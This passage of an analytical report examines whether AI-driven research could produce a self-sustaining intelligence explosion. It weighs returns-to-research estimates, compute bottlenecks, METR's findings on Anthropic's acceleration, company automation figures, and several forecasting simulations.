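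Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same every year. They warn that the resulting estimate "could be badly wrong".

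The first version has problems too. A different way of calculating compute prices lowers its estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold. If the first version were correct, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed the elasticity, yet it fell from 2.58 to −0.10. The data also come from a decade in which compute became cheap relative to researchers. In an explosion on fixed chips, AI labour would become cheap relative to compute, and nobody has observed how companies would respond to that.

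### Experiments with a fixed amount of compute

A more direct test would be to give similar research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare their progress. Random assignment matters because companies usually give more chips to their best researchers and most promising projects. If teams with ten times as much compute made little extra progress, a shortage of chips would be less of an obstacle to an intelligence explosion. Testing methods at the scale of the leading models would be expensive, because it takes enough chips to train one.

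*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a smaller experiment, held compute fixed and varied the researcher. It gave AI models and 24 human experts eight AI research problems, with 40 hours on a single H100 chip for each attempt. The person or model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. The best expert attempts needed 2.3 times as much compute as Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, to reach the same scores (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

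Better judgement can therefore replace some compute. In the constant-elasticity formula, a researcher who gets 2.3 times as much out of each experiment raises the ceiling on research input by the same factor. One such improvement would only delay the bottleneck, but this measure of judgement has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If it kept rising as software improved, the ceiling would keep rising too.

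More thinking between experiments may also help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer before it could sit idle, it used compute 1.38 times as efficiently, at 53 percent higher total cost. The interval for the efficiency ratio is 0.86 to 2.18, so the result is also consistent with no effect.

The tasks suited AI better than most research at the largest companies does, because they fit on one chip and scoring usually took less than ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of two models fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The quality of the final results, regardless of compute used, doubled every 14.6 months, much more slowly than efficiency did, and showed no sign of acceleration.

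The models also didn't invent new methods. An AI reviewer found no component new to the research literature in the 540 submissions it classified. The human experts' submissions had none either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little time to invent one. But if most past progress came from rare inventions like the Transformer, a test that produces only adaptations of known methods can't show how much compute the next such invention will take.

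The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest in which participants train a small language model to a set level of performance on eight H100 chips as fast as they can. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. Many of the early gains came from known techniques, but most of the later contributions were original. From January 2025, these later contributions cut the remaining time by 57 percent, nearly doubling training speed each year on the same hardware.

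METR (2026) estimated how much human work this took by interviewing two leading contributors and asking an AI model to judge the effort behind each record. Each 1 percent speed-up took about 16 hours of work, and this figure stayed roughly constant as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In the Jones law, constant effort per speed-up implies a β near zero and therefore a very high r. METR calls this evidence very weak and doubts that the effort would stay constant over a wider range. The estimate also omits most of the outside research that contributors drew on.

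The two contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." That supports the view that research can advance on fixed hardware, at least when an experiment takes minutes and costs little. It is much weaker evidence about models whose training takes months.

AI agents have used far more compute on the same problem. By April 2026, METR (2026) counted four recent speedrun records credited to AI agents. In May, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) described a two-week trial in which two agents tried to reduce the number of training steps. They did about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 chip-hours, and the better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2 percent fewer than the human baseline of 2,990. The agents achieved this largely by trying many variations.

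In its own trials, METR let agents spend up to $10,000 each, and most of the spending went to experiments. The best two agents made training about 1 to 1.5 percent faster, as much as one or two typical human contributions. Two older models recorded gains that disappeared when METR repeated the measurements.

Neither trial made the comparison Trammell proposes, between teams of different sizes, but METR tracked how results changed with spending. For the newer models, each doubling of the budget brought a roughly similar gain, so each further gain of that size cost about as much as all the previous ones combined. But a larger budget also bought more time, so these results can't be used to determine how many agents could usefully work on the problem at once.

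## Signs of feedback in benchmark records and inside AI companies

Small experiments can isolate one part of the feedback loop, but the whole loop runs inside a few companies that are also adding chips and staff. Benchmark scores and company records therefore reflect the combined effects of better AI and of more chips and staff. An observer has to separate these effects to tell which kind of acceleration is under way.

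### Benchmark trends

In January 2026, METR updated its record of time horizons, the length of software tasks that AI agents complete with a 50% success rate. Time horizons doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and have doubled every 131 days since 2023. In log points, they grew by 1.29 a year over the longer period and by 1.93 a year since 2023, which is about 50% faster.

The trend is less regular across individual models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* lists the horizons of three Claude models released about a year apart: four minutes in March 2024, then an hour and a half, then 12 hours. The horizon doubled every 3.2 months on average, but it grew about 22-fold in the first year and only 8-fold in the second. The newest models are also the hardest to measure. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, which is near the upper limit of what METR's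 tasks can measure.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, so it can track progress after any single test becomes too easy. A tenfold increase in training compute raises it by about 15 points. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used Anthropic's version of the index and estimated that the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

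Increases of this size have several possible causes. In the time-horizon model described earlier, the horizon grows at η · (1 + r) · n, where n is the growth rate of compute. This rate would rise by half if compute grew eightfold a year instead of fourfold, with no change in the returns to research. It would also rise by half if η went from 0.45 to 0.68, perhaps because companies had trained their models more on tasks like METR's. AI systems that help with research would raise it too, by making research input grow faster than the compute a company buys.

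### Fast progress and self-amplification

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, argues that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplifying feedback. He defines a reproduction number, much like the one for an epidemic. It is the gain in research productivity that better AI could bring, multiplied by the fraction of that gain that survives testing, review and deployment, and divided by the rate at which progress gets harder. If the number is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, and if it is below 1, the effects die away. The number equals a · r if ln A measures capability and people and AI combine in the Cobb-Douglas mix.

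In his basic model, more money and staff speed up progress without changing the reproduction number. The pace can therefore be misleading. In two earlier examples, the company whose acceleration depends on buying chips speeds up proportionally more. With an r of 1.2, full automation and fixed compute, the growth rate of software efficiency rises from 0.83 to 1.10 in three years, an increase of a third. With an r of 0.8 and compute growing by 65 percent a year, it rises from 0.40 to 0.63 in the same time, an increase of more than half.

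Burtsev also allows for the delay, τ, before an improvement returns as a better AI researcher. With full automation and r slightly above 1, a small lead over the expected path grows at a yearly rate of about

gβ(r − 1) / (1 + gβrτ)

For the company with an r of 1.2, a growth rate of 0.83, a β of 0.5 and a six-month delay, this rate is 0.067. A small lead would take about ten years to double at the company's initial pace. The company has passed the threshold, but ordinary noise in benchmark scores could hide this for years. Faster research makes the lead double sooner, but the rate can't exceed ln(r)/τ. With these values, a lead takes at least about 1.9 years to double unless the development cycle gets shorter.

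Companies that learn from each other can also cross the threshold together. Suppose two similar companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain another 0.4 from each other's. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but their combined number is 1.1. Data from inside one company could then show weak feedback even though the industry was sustaining its own acceleration.

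### Separating feedback from purchased inputs

The Jones law suggests what to measure. Let Z be the research inputs that a company buys, which are its staff and its chips, counted by their raw computing power. Under the Cobb-Douglas mix, research input is then A^a · Z, so

g = δ · Z^λ · A^(aλ−β)

As software improves, the growth rate produced by a given amount of bought input rises if a · r is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Progress that speeds up by more than Z can explain would therefore be evidence of returns-driven acceleration.

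Suppose the pace of progress doubles while purchased inputs triple. With λ at 0.6, the inputs alone would raise the pace 1.93-fold, leaving almost none of the increase to attribute to feedback. If purchased inputs had grown only 1.5-fold, they would raise the pace 1.28-fold, and something else would have to account for the remaining factor of 1.57.

The way an analyst counts inputs can reverse the conclusion about whether feedback exists. Progress per human researcher rises whenever a company buys enough chips, so it can suggest feedback where there is none. Counting all the research done by AI systems as an input can hide feedback, because the contribution of better AI then looks like extra spending.

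Even a correct count can't show that an acceleration will last, because a rising automated share also speeds up growth temporarily. The ratio of software growth to input growth can't show this either, because it can rise for years after a hiring boom begins even if the returns to research haven't changed.

If compute growth slowed for several years and capabilities kept speeding up, that would be a clearer test. But a clean slowdown may be hard to find. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company put security restrictions on research with its new Astra model in August 2026. The chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent within a week, but researchers moved other work onto the freed chips and made up about 85 percent of the drop. An outsider who knew only about the restrictions would have greatly overestimated the loss of compute.

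### What company figures measure

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to publish figures on how much of their research is done by AI. Most of these figures measure work that goes into research, so they can rise much faster than the pace of progress does.

Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This share is weak evidence of how much AI sped up research. If writing code took a fifth of a researcher's week and AI did all of it instantly, the researcher could do at most 25 percent more of everything else.

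The amount of code is more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. METR's Kwa (2026) assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before. Under that assumption, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. Human review has also become a bottleneck at Anthropic, so finished research does not increase as much as code does.

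Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude was leading 26 percent of the company's model research and development, up from none in February. ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. About 90 percent of the work involved collaboration, in which Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. None of it was fully autonomous. These percentages don't measure how much the work contributes to progress. A task that takes AI a day may contribute far less than a researcher's decision to abandon a bad idea.

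By mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. Willison (2026) notes that this figure was close to zero in February and rose steeply from late July, and guesses that staff had just received access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. But an agent-day isn't equal to a day of human research. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning was a minimal share of the agents' output.

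The number of experiments per active researcher, a closer measure of research progress than hours or code, also reached a record in August. But OpenAI's compute had grown significantly too, and more chips allow more experiments even without better AI. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because research has many bottlenecks.

Judgement about what to try next may be a bottleneck. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked Claude models to suggest a better step. A Claude judge that could see how each session turned out preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64 percent of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. On 127 moments when the researcher's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models'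 suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people find it hard to estimate such gains accurately. METR (2026) also surveyed technical workers, asking separately about speed and the value of the work because AI can greatly speed up tasks of little value. Those workers reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold.

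Even if the fourfold figure is correct, progress would speed up less than fourfold. If human work has a weight of one third in research and compute makes up the rest, a fourfold gain in human work raises research input only 1.6-fold. With λ at 0.6, the pace of progress then rises 1.3-fold. If human work were the only input, the same λ would give a 2.3-fold rise.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

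METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026 to estimate the pace of progress more directly. A team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff interviewed around 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

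Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, progress without the extra help from AI would have been 1.2 times as fast as before.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public report in August said AI had sped up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of July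 2026 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR's findings are the best public evidence that feedback has become strong enough to change the pace of progress, but they don't show that Anthropic would pass the frozen-inputs test. Training compute is only one of the inputs Anthropic buys, and running its roughly 30,000 research and engineering agents also takes chips. The share of work that Claude leads also rose from zero to a quarter in six months, and a rise that fast can speed up progress even when a · r is below 1. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but a year is too short to tell whether the acceleration would outlast growth in chips and automation.

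### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how close AI research is to self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, each feedback loop is a chain of effects, and its strength is the product of the elasticities along the chain. If one link turns a 1 percent increase into a 0.5 percent increase and the next turns 1 percent into 0.8 percent, the loop's strength is 0.4. As in the earlier model of combined loops, the strengths add up, and their sum must exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself.

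For the main loop, in which better software makes AI more capable and more capable AI improves software, the condition is

r · q · k > 1

where q is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and k is the number of points gained from one log point of software efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, because software efficiency, staff and experiment compute have each roughly tripled every year. They set k at 6.5, the slope of the index against training compute. The condition then requires q to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

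Raising the index score by one point takes about 15 percent more software efficiency, which takes about 15 percent more cumulative research when r is 1. Each one-point gain must therefore raise research effort by at least that much to keep growth from slowing. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

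To estimate the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues start in February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Studies had not then clearly shown that AI improved engineering work. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet. If AI raised research productivity fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point raised it by about 9 percent. The main loop would then have a strength of about 0.56, a little over half the required strength.

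Both numbers depend on uncertain assumptions. The next table changes one at a time:

| Assumption | Productivity gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 15% | 9% |
| Software efficiency grows 10-fold a year, not 3-fold | 7% | 9% |
| AI doubled staff output instead of quadrupling it | 15% | 4% |
| Human work has a weight of one third in research | 15% | 3% |
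| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 15% | 17% |

The tenfold figure is Ho's best guess for 2026, and on its own it would put the loop above the threshold. But research input has probably also grown faster recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If spending on running agents is 5 percent of research spending and grows at that pace, the gain needed in the second row rises from 7 to about 10 percent, which is again above the estimate.

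The middle rows are more likely to be right than the original 9 percent estimate of the average gain, because Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high and note that human labour is only part of research. As the last row shows, the average covers a period of rapid change, so a loop could cross the threshold near the end of the period while its average stayed well below it.

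The calculation also gets r by dividing software growth by research growth, which is unreliable during an acceleration. It sets k equal to the effect of training compute, which assumes that software gains help equally at every scale, but experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest they don't. The survey was about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Claude Opus 4.8.

Several signs suggest that the gain per point is rising. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Claude's suggestions for the next research step improved within a few months. OpenAI also moved a lot of compute to coding agents, probably because they were becoming more useful. That shift can't continue at the same pace for long, because a share that grows 100-fold every six months goes from 0.01 percent to 100 percent in a year.

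The estimate also leaves out other loops. AI revenue pays for more compute and data, but Cunningham and colleagues expect that loop to be slower. In another loop, more efficient inference makes AI cheaper to run, so it can do more research on the same chips. Together, these loops would have to supply the remaining 0.44. The inference loop currently looks weak, because METR's agents improved NanoGPT training cheaply at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run.

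Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI research is probably not in a self-sustaining acceleration now, but could enter one soon. The first claim is fairly well supported for the period since February 2025 as a whole, but it is much less certain for the latest models because nobody has measured how much each one adds to research.

### Data that companies could publish

AI companies already hold much of the missing data. Besides the training compute and separate counts of researchers and engineers mentioned earlier, Cunningham and colleagues ask for:

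| Data | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| Spending on staff, experiments and running AI researchers, year by year | Growth of total research input and the weight of AI in it |
| Total research spending, with a price index for AI research | A second estimate of the same growth |
| Post-training compute and spending on data | Progress that training-compute figures miss |
| Efficiency gains at several scales of training | How far progress depends on larger training runs |
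| Trials that give some researchers a more capable model | The productivity gain from each point of capability |
| Results of AI systems on real training problems, and AI's share of technical advances | How much AI contributes on its own |

The trials would replace the weakest number in the calculation, which is a guess about how people would work without AI. A company could give half its teams a new model a month before the others and compare their results to measure what the new model adds.

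Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper ways to learn whether compute limits research. One is to run the randomized trial described earlier with AI workers instead of people. The other is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either alone would add little but doubling both would add a lot, a large AI workforce on a fixed stock of chips would soon lack the compute to run its experiments.

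## What simulations of an intelligence explosion find

Until companies publish such data, forecasters have to guess some of the values and calculate what would follow. Most run a simulation thousands of times, each time drawing every uncertain value at random from a plausible range. The share of runs that end in an explosion depends on the ranges and equations the forecaster chooses. It also depends on what counts as an explosion, because AI can compress several years of progress into one even if progress is slowing by the end of that year.

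### Full automation with constant returns

The simplest calculation is the one by Chan and colleagues described earlier. It uses a single set of values, with full automation, fixed compute, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01.

The growth rate rises tenfold once A has doubled about 8.5 times, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one 76 percent as long as the one before, so nine doublings take

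4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then software efficiency has risen 512-fold, and a year's worth of today's progress takes about five weeks.

The result depends most on λ. With β at 1.01, any λ of 1 or less puts r below 1. If λ is 0.81, for example, r is 0.8, which lies within the 90% intervals for both computer vision and reinforcement learning. Each doubling then takes 15 percent longer than the one before.

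Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, so their entire speed-up comes from the feedback loop. The last column of the next table shows what happens if r is 0.8 but research becomes eight times as fast on the day AI takes over:

| Doubling of A | Months if r = 1.39 | Months if r = 0.8 | Months if r = 0.8, after an eightfold jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| Third | 2.6 | 6.0 | 0.7 |
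| Fifth | 1.5 | 7.9 | 1.0 |
| Seventh | 0.9 | 10.4 | 1.3 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 13.8 | 1.7 |
| All nine | 17 | 76 | 9.5 |

After the jump, progress slows from the first day, yet nine doublings take only nine and a half months. A company in this position would have better software than the accelerating company for about 18 months. The accelerating company would then overtake it shortly before reaching a singularity in month 19.

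### A jump followed by falling returns

Forethought's simulation includes such a jump and a limit on how efficient software can become. It assumes that AI does all the research, that compute stays fixed, and that AI labour and experiment compute each have a weight of one half in research. The median values of λ and β are 0.6 and 0.25, so λ/β is 2.4. Multiplying this by labour's weight gives 1.2, the r that Forethought reports.

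| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| Returns to AI labour (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limit, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Response of the pace to more parallel labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

To estimate the initial speed-up, Forethought imagines replacing each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. In its formula, 30 times as many researchers make progress 2.8 times as fast, because parallel efforts overlap. Faster thinking multiplies this by 5.5, for a total of about 15. Five AI researchers surveyed about the same scenario gave an average answer equivalent to a tenfold speed-up in software progress. Forethought chose a more cautious median of 8, since earlier AI systems may already have found the easiest improvements.

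The supply of AI labour could be larger than this. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate around 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person a day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would match the work of 20 million human researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower.

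Forethought derived its median r from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. It doubled that estimate to allow for more capable models, raised it to 4 for post-training, and then lowered it to 1.2 with the reductions mentioned earlier. Without either upward adjustment, the median would be below 1.

The limit is the most speculative input. Forethought estimates that a lifetime of human learning takes about 10^24 operations, and assumes that training the first AI able to automate research will take about 10^28. Matching human learning would then make training 10,000 times as efficient. Forethought expects that a further gain of 10^4 to 10^10 times is possible, partly because the brain learns from very little data for its size. In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of A and reaches zero at the limit.

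Forethought reports its results in years of overall AI progress. It assumes that half of recent progress came from software, so three years of progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before, on average. An initial speed-up of at least sixfold would be enough if the pace then stayed the same. The range from 2 to 32 covers four doublings, all equally likely, and about 60 percent of it lies above 6. The last column of the next table extends this calculation to the other results, ignoring the limit on software:

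| Overall progress | Simulation | If the pace stayed constant after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years in 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years in 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years in 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years in 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The one-year results are almost the same as if there had been no acceleration after the jump. Some draws speed up further and others slow down, and these effects roughly cancel out. High returns matter much more for the four-month results, which require a short burst of extremely fast progress.

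With every input at its median, r falls below 1 within about five months. Until then, the feedback loop raises the pace by less than a third, while the jump raises it eightfold. The size of the jump is therefore the most important assumption for a typical draw.

Forethought also tried a version in which the speed-up builds gradually over five years, starting from today's AI. The chance of ten years of progress in one rises from 18 to 32 percent. But this version also has a higher median r (1.7) and starts further from the limit, so the gradual start may not be the cause.

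### When people keep some of the tasks

Tadepalli's simulation uses the model described earlier, in which people always keep some tasks, and both capability (the share of tasks AI can do) and efficiency (its output per unit of compute) must improve fast enough. Research input can't exceed the combined supply of human and AI labour, which grows only if efficiency improves. It also can't exceed

L / s^(1/(1−σ))

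where L is the number of human researchers, s is the share of tasks that only people can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61, so halving the human share raises this ceiling about sixfold.

Each limit has its own returns, and acceleration sustains itself only if both exceed 1. The efficiency returns are the 1.07 given earlier (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). The capability returns are how many times the ceiling doubles each time cumulative research doubles.

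Nobody has a full list of research tasks, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate the shrinking share of research left to humans. The method assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. It also assumes that the lengths of long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, so each doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining work. Tadepalli estimates that fraction at 60 percent.

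The time horizon has grown by 1.93 a year since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. At this pace, the human share would shrink by 1.16 a year in log terms and the ceiling would rise by about 3.0. Dividing the ceiling's rise by staff growth of 0.86 gives capability returns of 3.45, allowing for rounding, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

The evidence for this number is thin. The 60 percent figure comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and METR's tasks have clearer goals and easier scoring than most research. Including tasks longer than one hour would reduce the capability returns to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero, so that tasks can't substitute for each other, has nearly the same effect. Either change alone leaves the returns above 1, but making both changes reduces the returns to about 0.5.

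Tadepalli then ran 200,000 draws:

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (explosion) | 49% |
| Only capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80 percent of draws. Knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24 percent. An explosion occurred in 85 percent of the draws in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

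The 49 percent is the share of draws that end in an explosion, and Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of one. The draws come from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and the result changes greatly if those ranges move. In the median draw, efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year. With the same spread, about 84 percent of draws would end in an explosion if the median were tenfold, which is Ho's best guess for training efficiency, and fewer than a third would if it were twofold.

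The model also includes only the compute that AI researchers run on, so a shortage of chips for experiments or for training new models can't slow progress. Chan and colleagues leave out the same bottlenecks. Including them could turn some of Tadepalli's simulated explosions into slowdowns. On the other hand, the model may understate how much an AI with much better research judgement than any person would help, because it counts such an AI only as an efficiency gain.

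People also keep some of the work in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which has eight parameters and makes deliberately cautious assumptions. In it, AI can't make up for a shortage of human labour on the remaining tasks, so automating 90 percent of tasks makes labour ten times as productive, and automating 99 percent makes it a hundred times as productive. Unlike in the other models discussed so far, compute and staff keep growing, though more slowly after 2029.

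In the median run, AI automates 99 percent of AI research by late 2032. Most runs end with software 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient by 2035, and with 300 to 3,000 times as much research output. None of the runs would pass the frozen-inputs test. Even with the most favourable values in METR's ranges, a 1 percent gain in software efficiency raises research output by at most 0.23 percent through further automation, while rising difficulty lowers it by at least 0.3 percent. Growing compute contributes more to research output than growing labour does, so the progress is mostly input-driven.

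### Better judgement instead of more researchers

In the *AI Futures Model* (2025), explosive growth comes mainly from research judgement, which the model's makers call "research taste". The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, built the simulation. In it, AI first automates coding, then learns to choose research directions and experiments as well as the best human researcher, and finally improves itself without human help. The group expects better taste to matter more than extra coding in the last stage, because even a company with a huge supply of AI programmers would have limited compute for experiments.

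The returns in this model depend on whether taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. If each doubling of A doubles the value of an experiment m times, while coding and compute stay the same, the growth rate is proportional to A^(m−β). Growth therefore accelerates if m is greater than β. The ratio m/β has the same role as r in the other models.

With median values, each doubling of AI's contribution to the speed of research takes 20 percent longer than the last, which corresponds to an m/β of about 0.8. In 38 percent of simulations, better taste alone makes the doublings get faster. In 17 percent, they speed up at least as much as in the group's earlier model for *AI 2027*, where each doubling took about 70 percent as long as the last, which corresponds to an m/β of about 2.

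The most important assumption is how quickly AI's research taste improves. The AI Futures Project had no long record of research taste, so it based its estimate on how quickly AI had moved from typical to top human performance on other measures. The new estimate is the main reason the current model gives a lower chance of a fast explosion than the old one.

The older forecast of when AI would automate coding also contained an error about returns. It assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast. Under the Jones law, the boost to growth fades. Correcting this error and lowering the estimated help from early AI systems moved the predicted date back by about two years.

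With values chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the simulation gives a 26 percent chance that AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 43 percent chance that it does so within three. Superintelligence here means AI that is far better than the best humans at almost every mental task. Compute keeps growing in the simulation, so some of these fast transitions would not happen with a fixed stock of chips. Lifland's own three-year forecast is higher, at 60 percent, partly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy.

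The group's simulation now includes the time needed to train each new AI model, which reduces the chance of a very fast explosion. Forethought tested a similar change and found that it made little difference, because longer retraining also softens the later slowdown in its simulation.

### Why the results differ

The simulations differ in what better AI adds to research and in whether compute keeps growing:

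| Simulation | What better AI adds | Compute | Runs in which growth can accelerate on fixed compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | More researchers | Fixed | The single case they calculate |
| Forethought | More researchers, with r falling towards zero | Fixed | About 60%, until r falls below 1 |
| Tadepalli | More AI labour on a growing share of tasks | Fixed | 49% |
| AI Futures Project | Better research taste | Grows | 38% from taste alone |
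| METR | A growing share of automated tasks | Grows | None |

None of these simulations includes the feedback from AI revenue to chip purchases, which helps produce a singularity within six years in the economy-wide simulation described earlier. They also leave out Trammell's separate limit on how many researchers can usefully work in parallel.

A one-time jump in research speed can look like self-sustaining acceleration when AI takes over research gradually. If automation made research eight times as fast over three years, with no other change, the pace would double every year for three years and then stop rising.

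An acceleration can also be temporary when returns (r) start above 1, as in Forethought's median case, because it lasts only while r stays above 1. The models by Tadepalli and by Chan and colleagues assume constant returns, so they can't show when an acceleration would end.

Forecasters can therefore disagree about whether the same future is an explosion. Suppose r starts at 0.9, but research becomes 16 times as fast when AI takes it over. Progress slows from then on, so this fails Tadepalli's test, yet Forethought's model produces three years of progress within one year. Now suppose there is no initial speedup and r is 1.07, Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency. This passes Tadepalli's test if capability keeps up, but with λ at 0.6, the growth rate would take almost 14 years to double.
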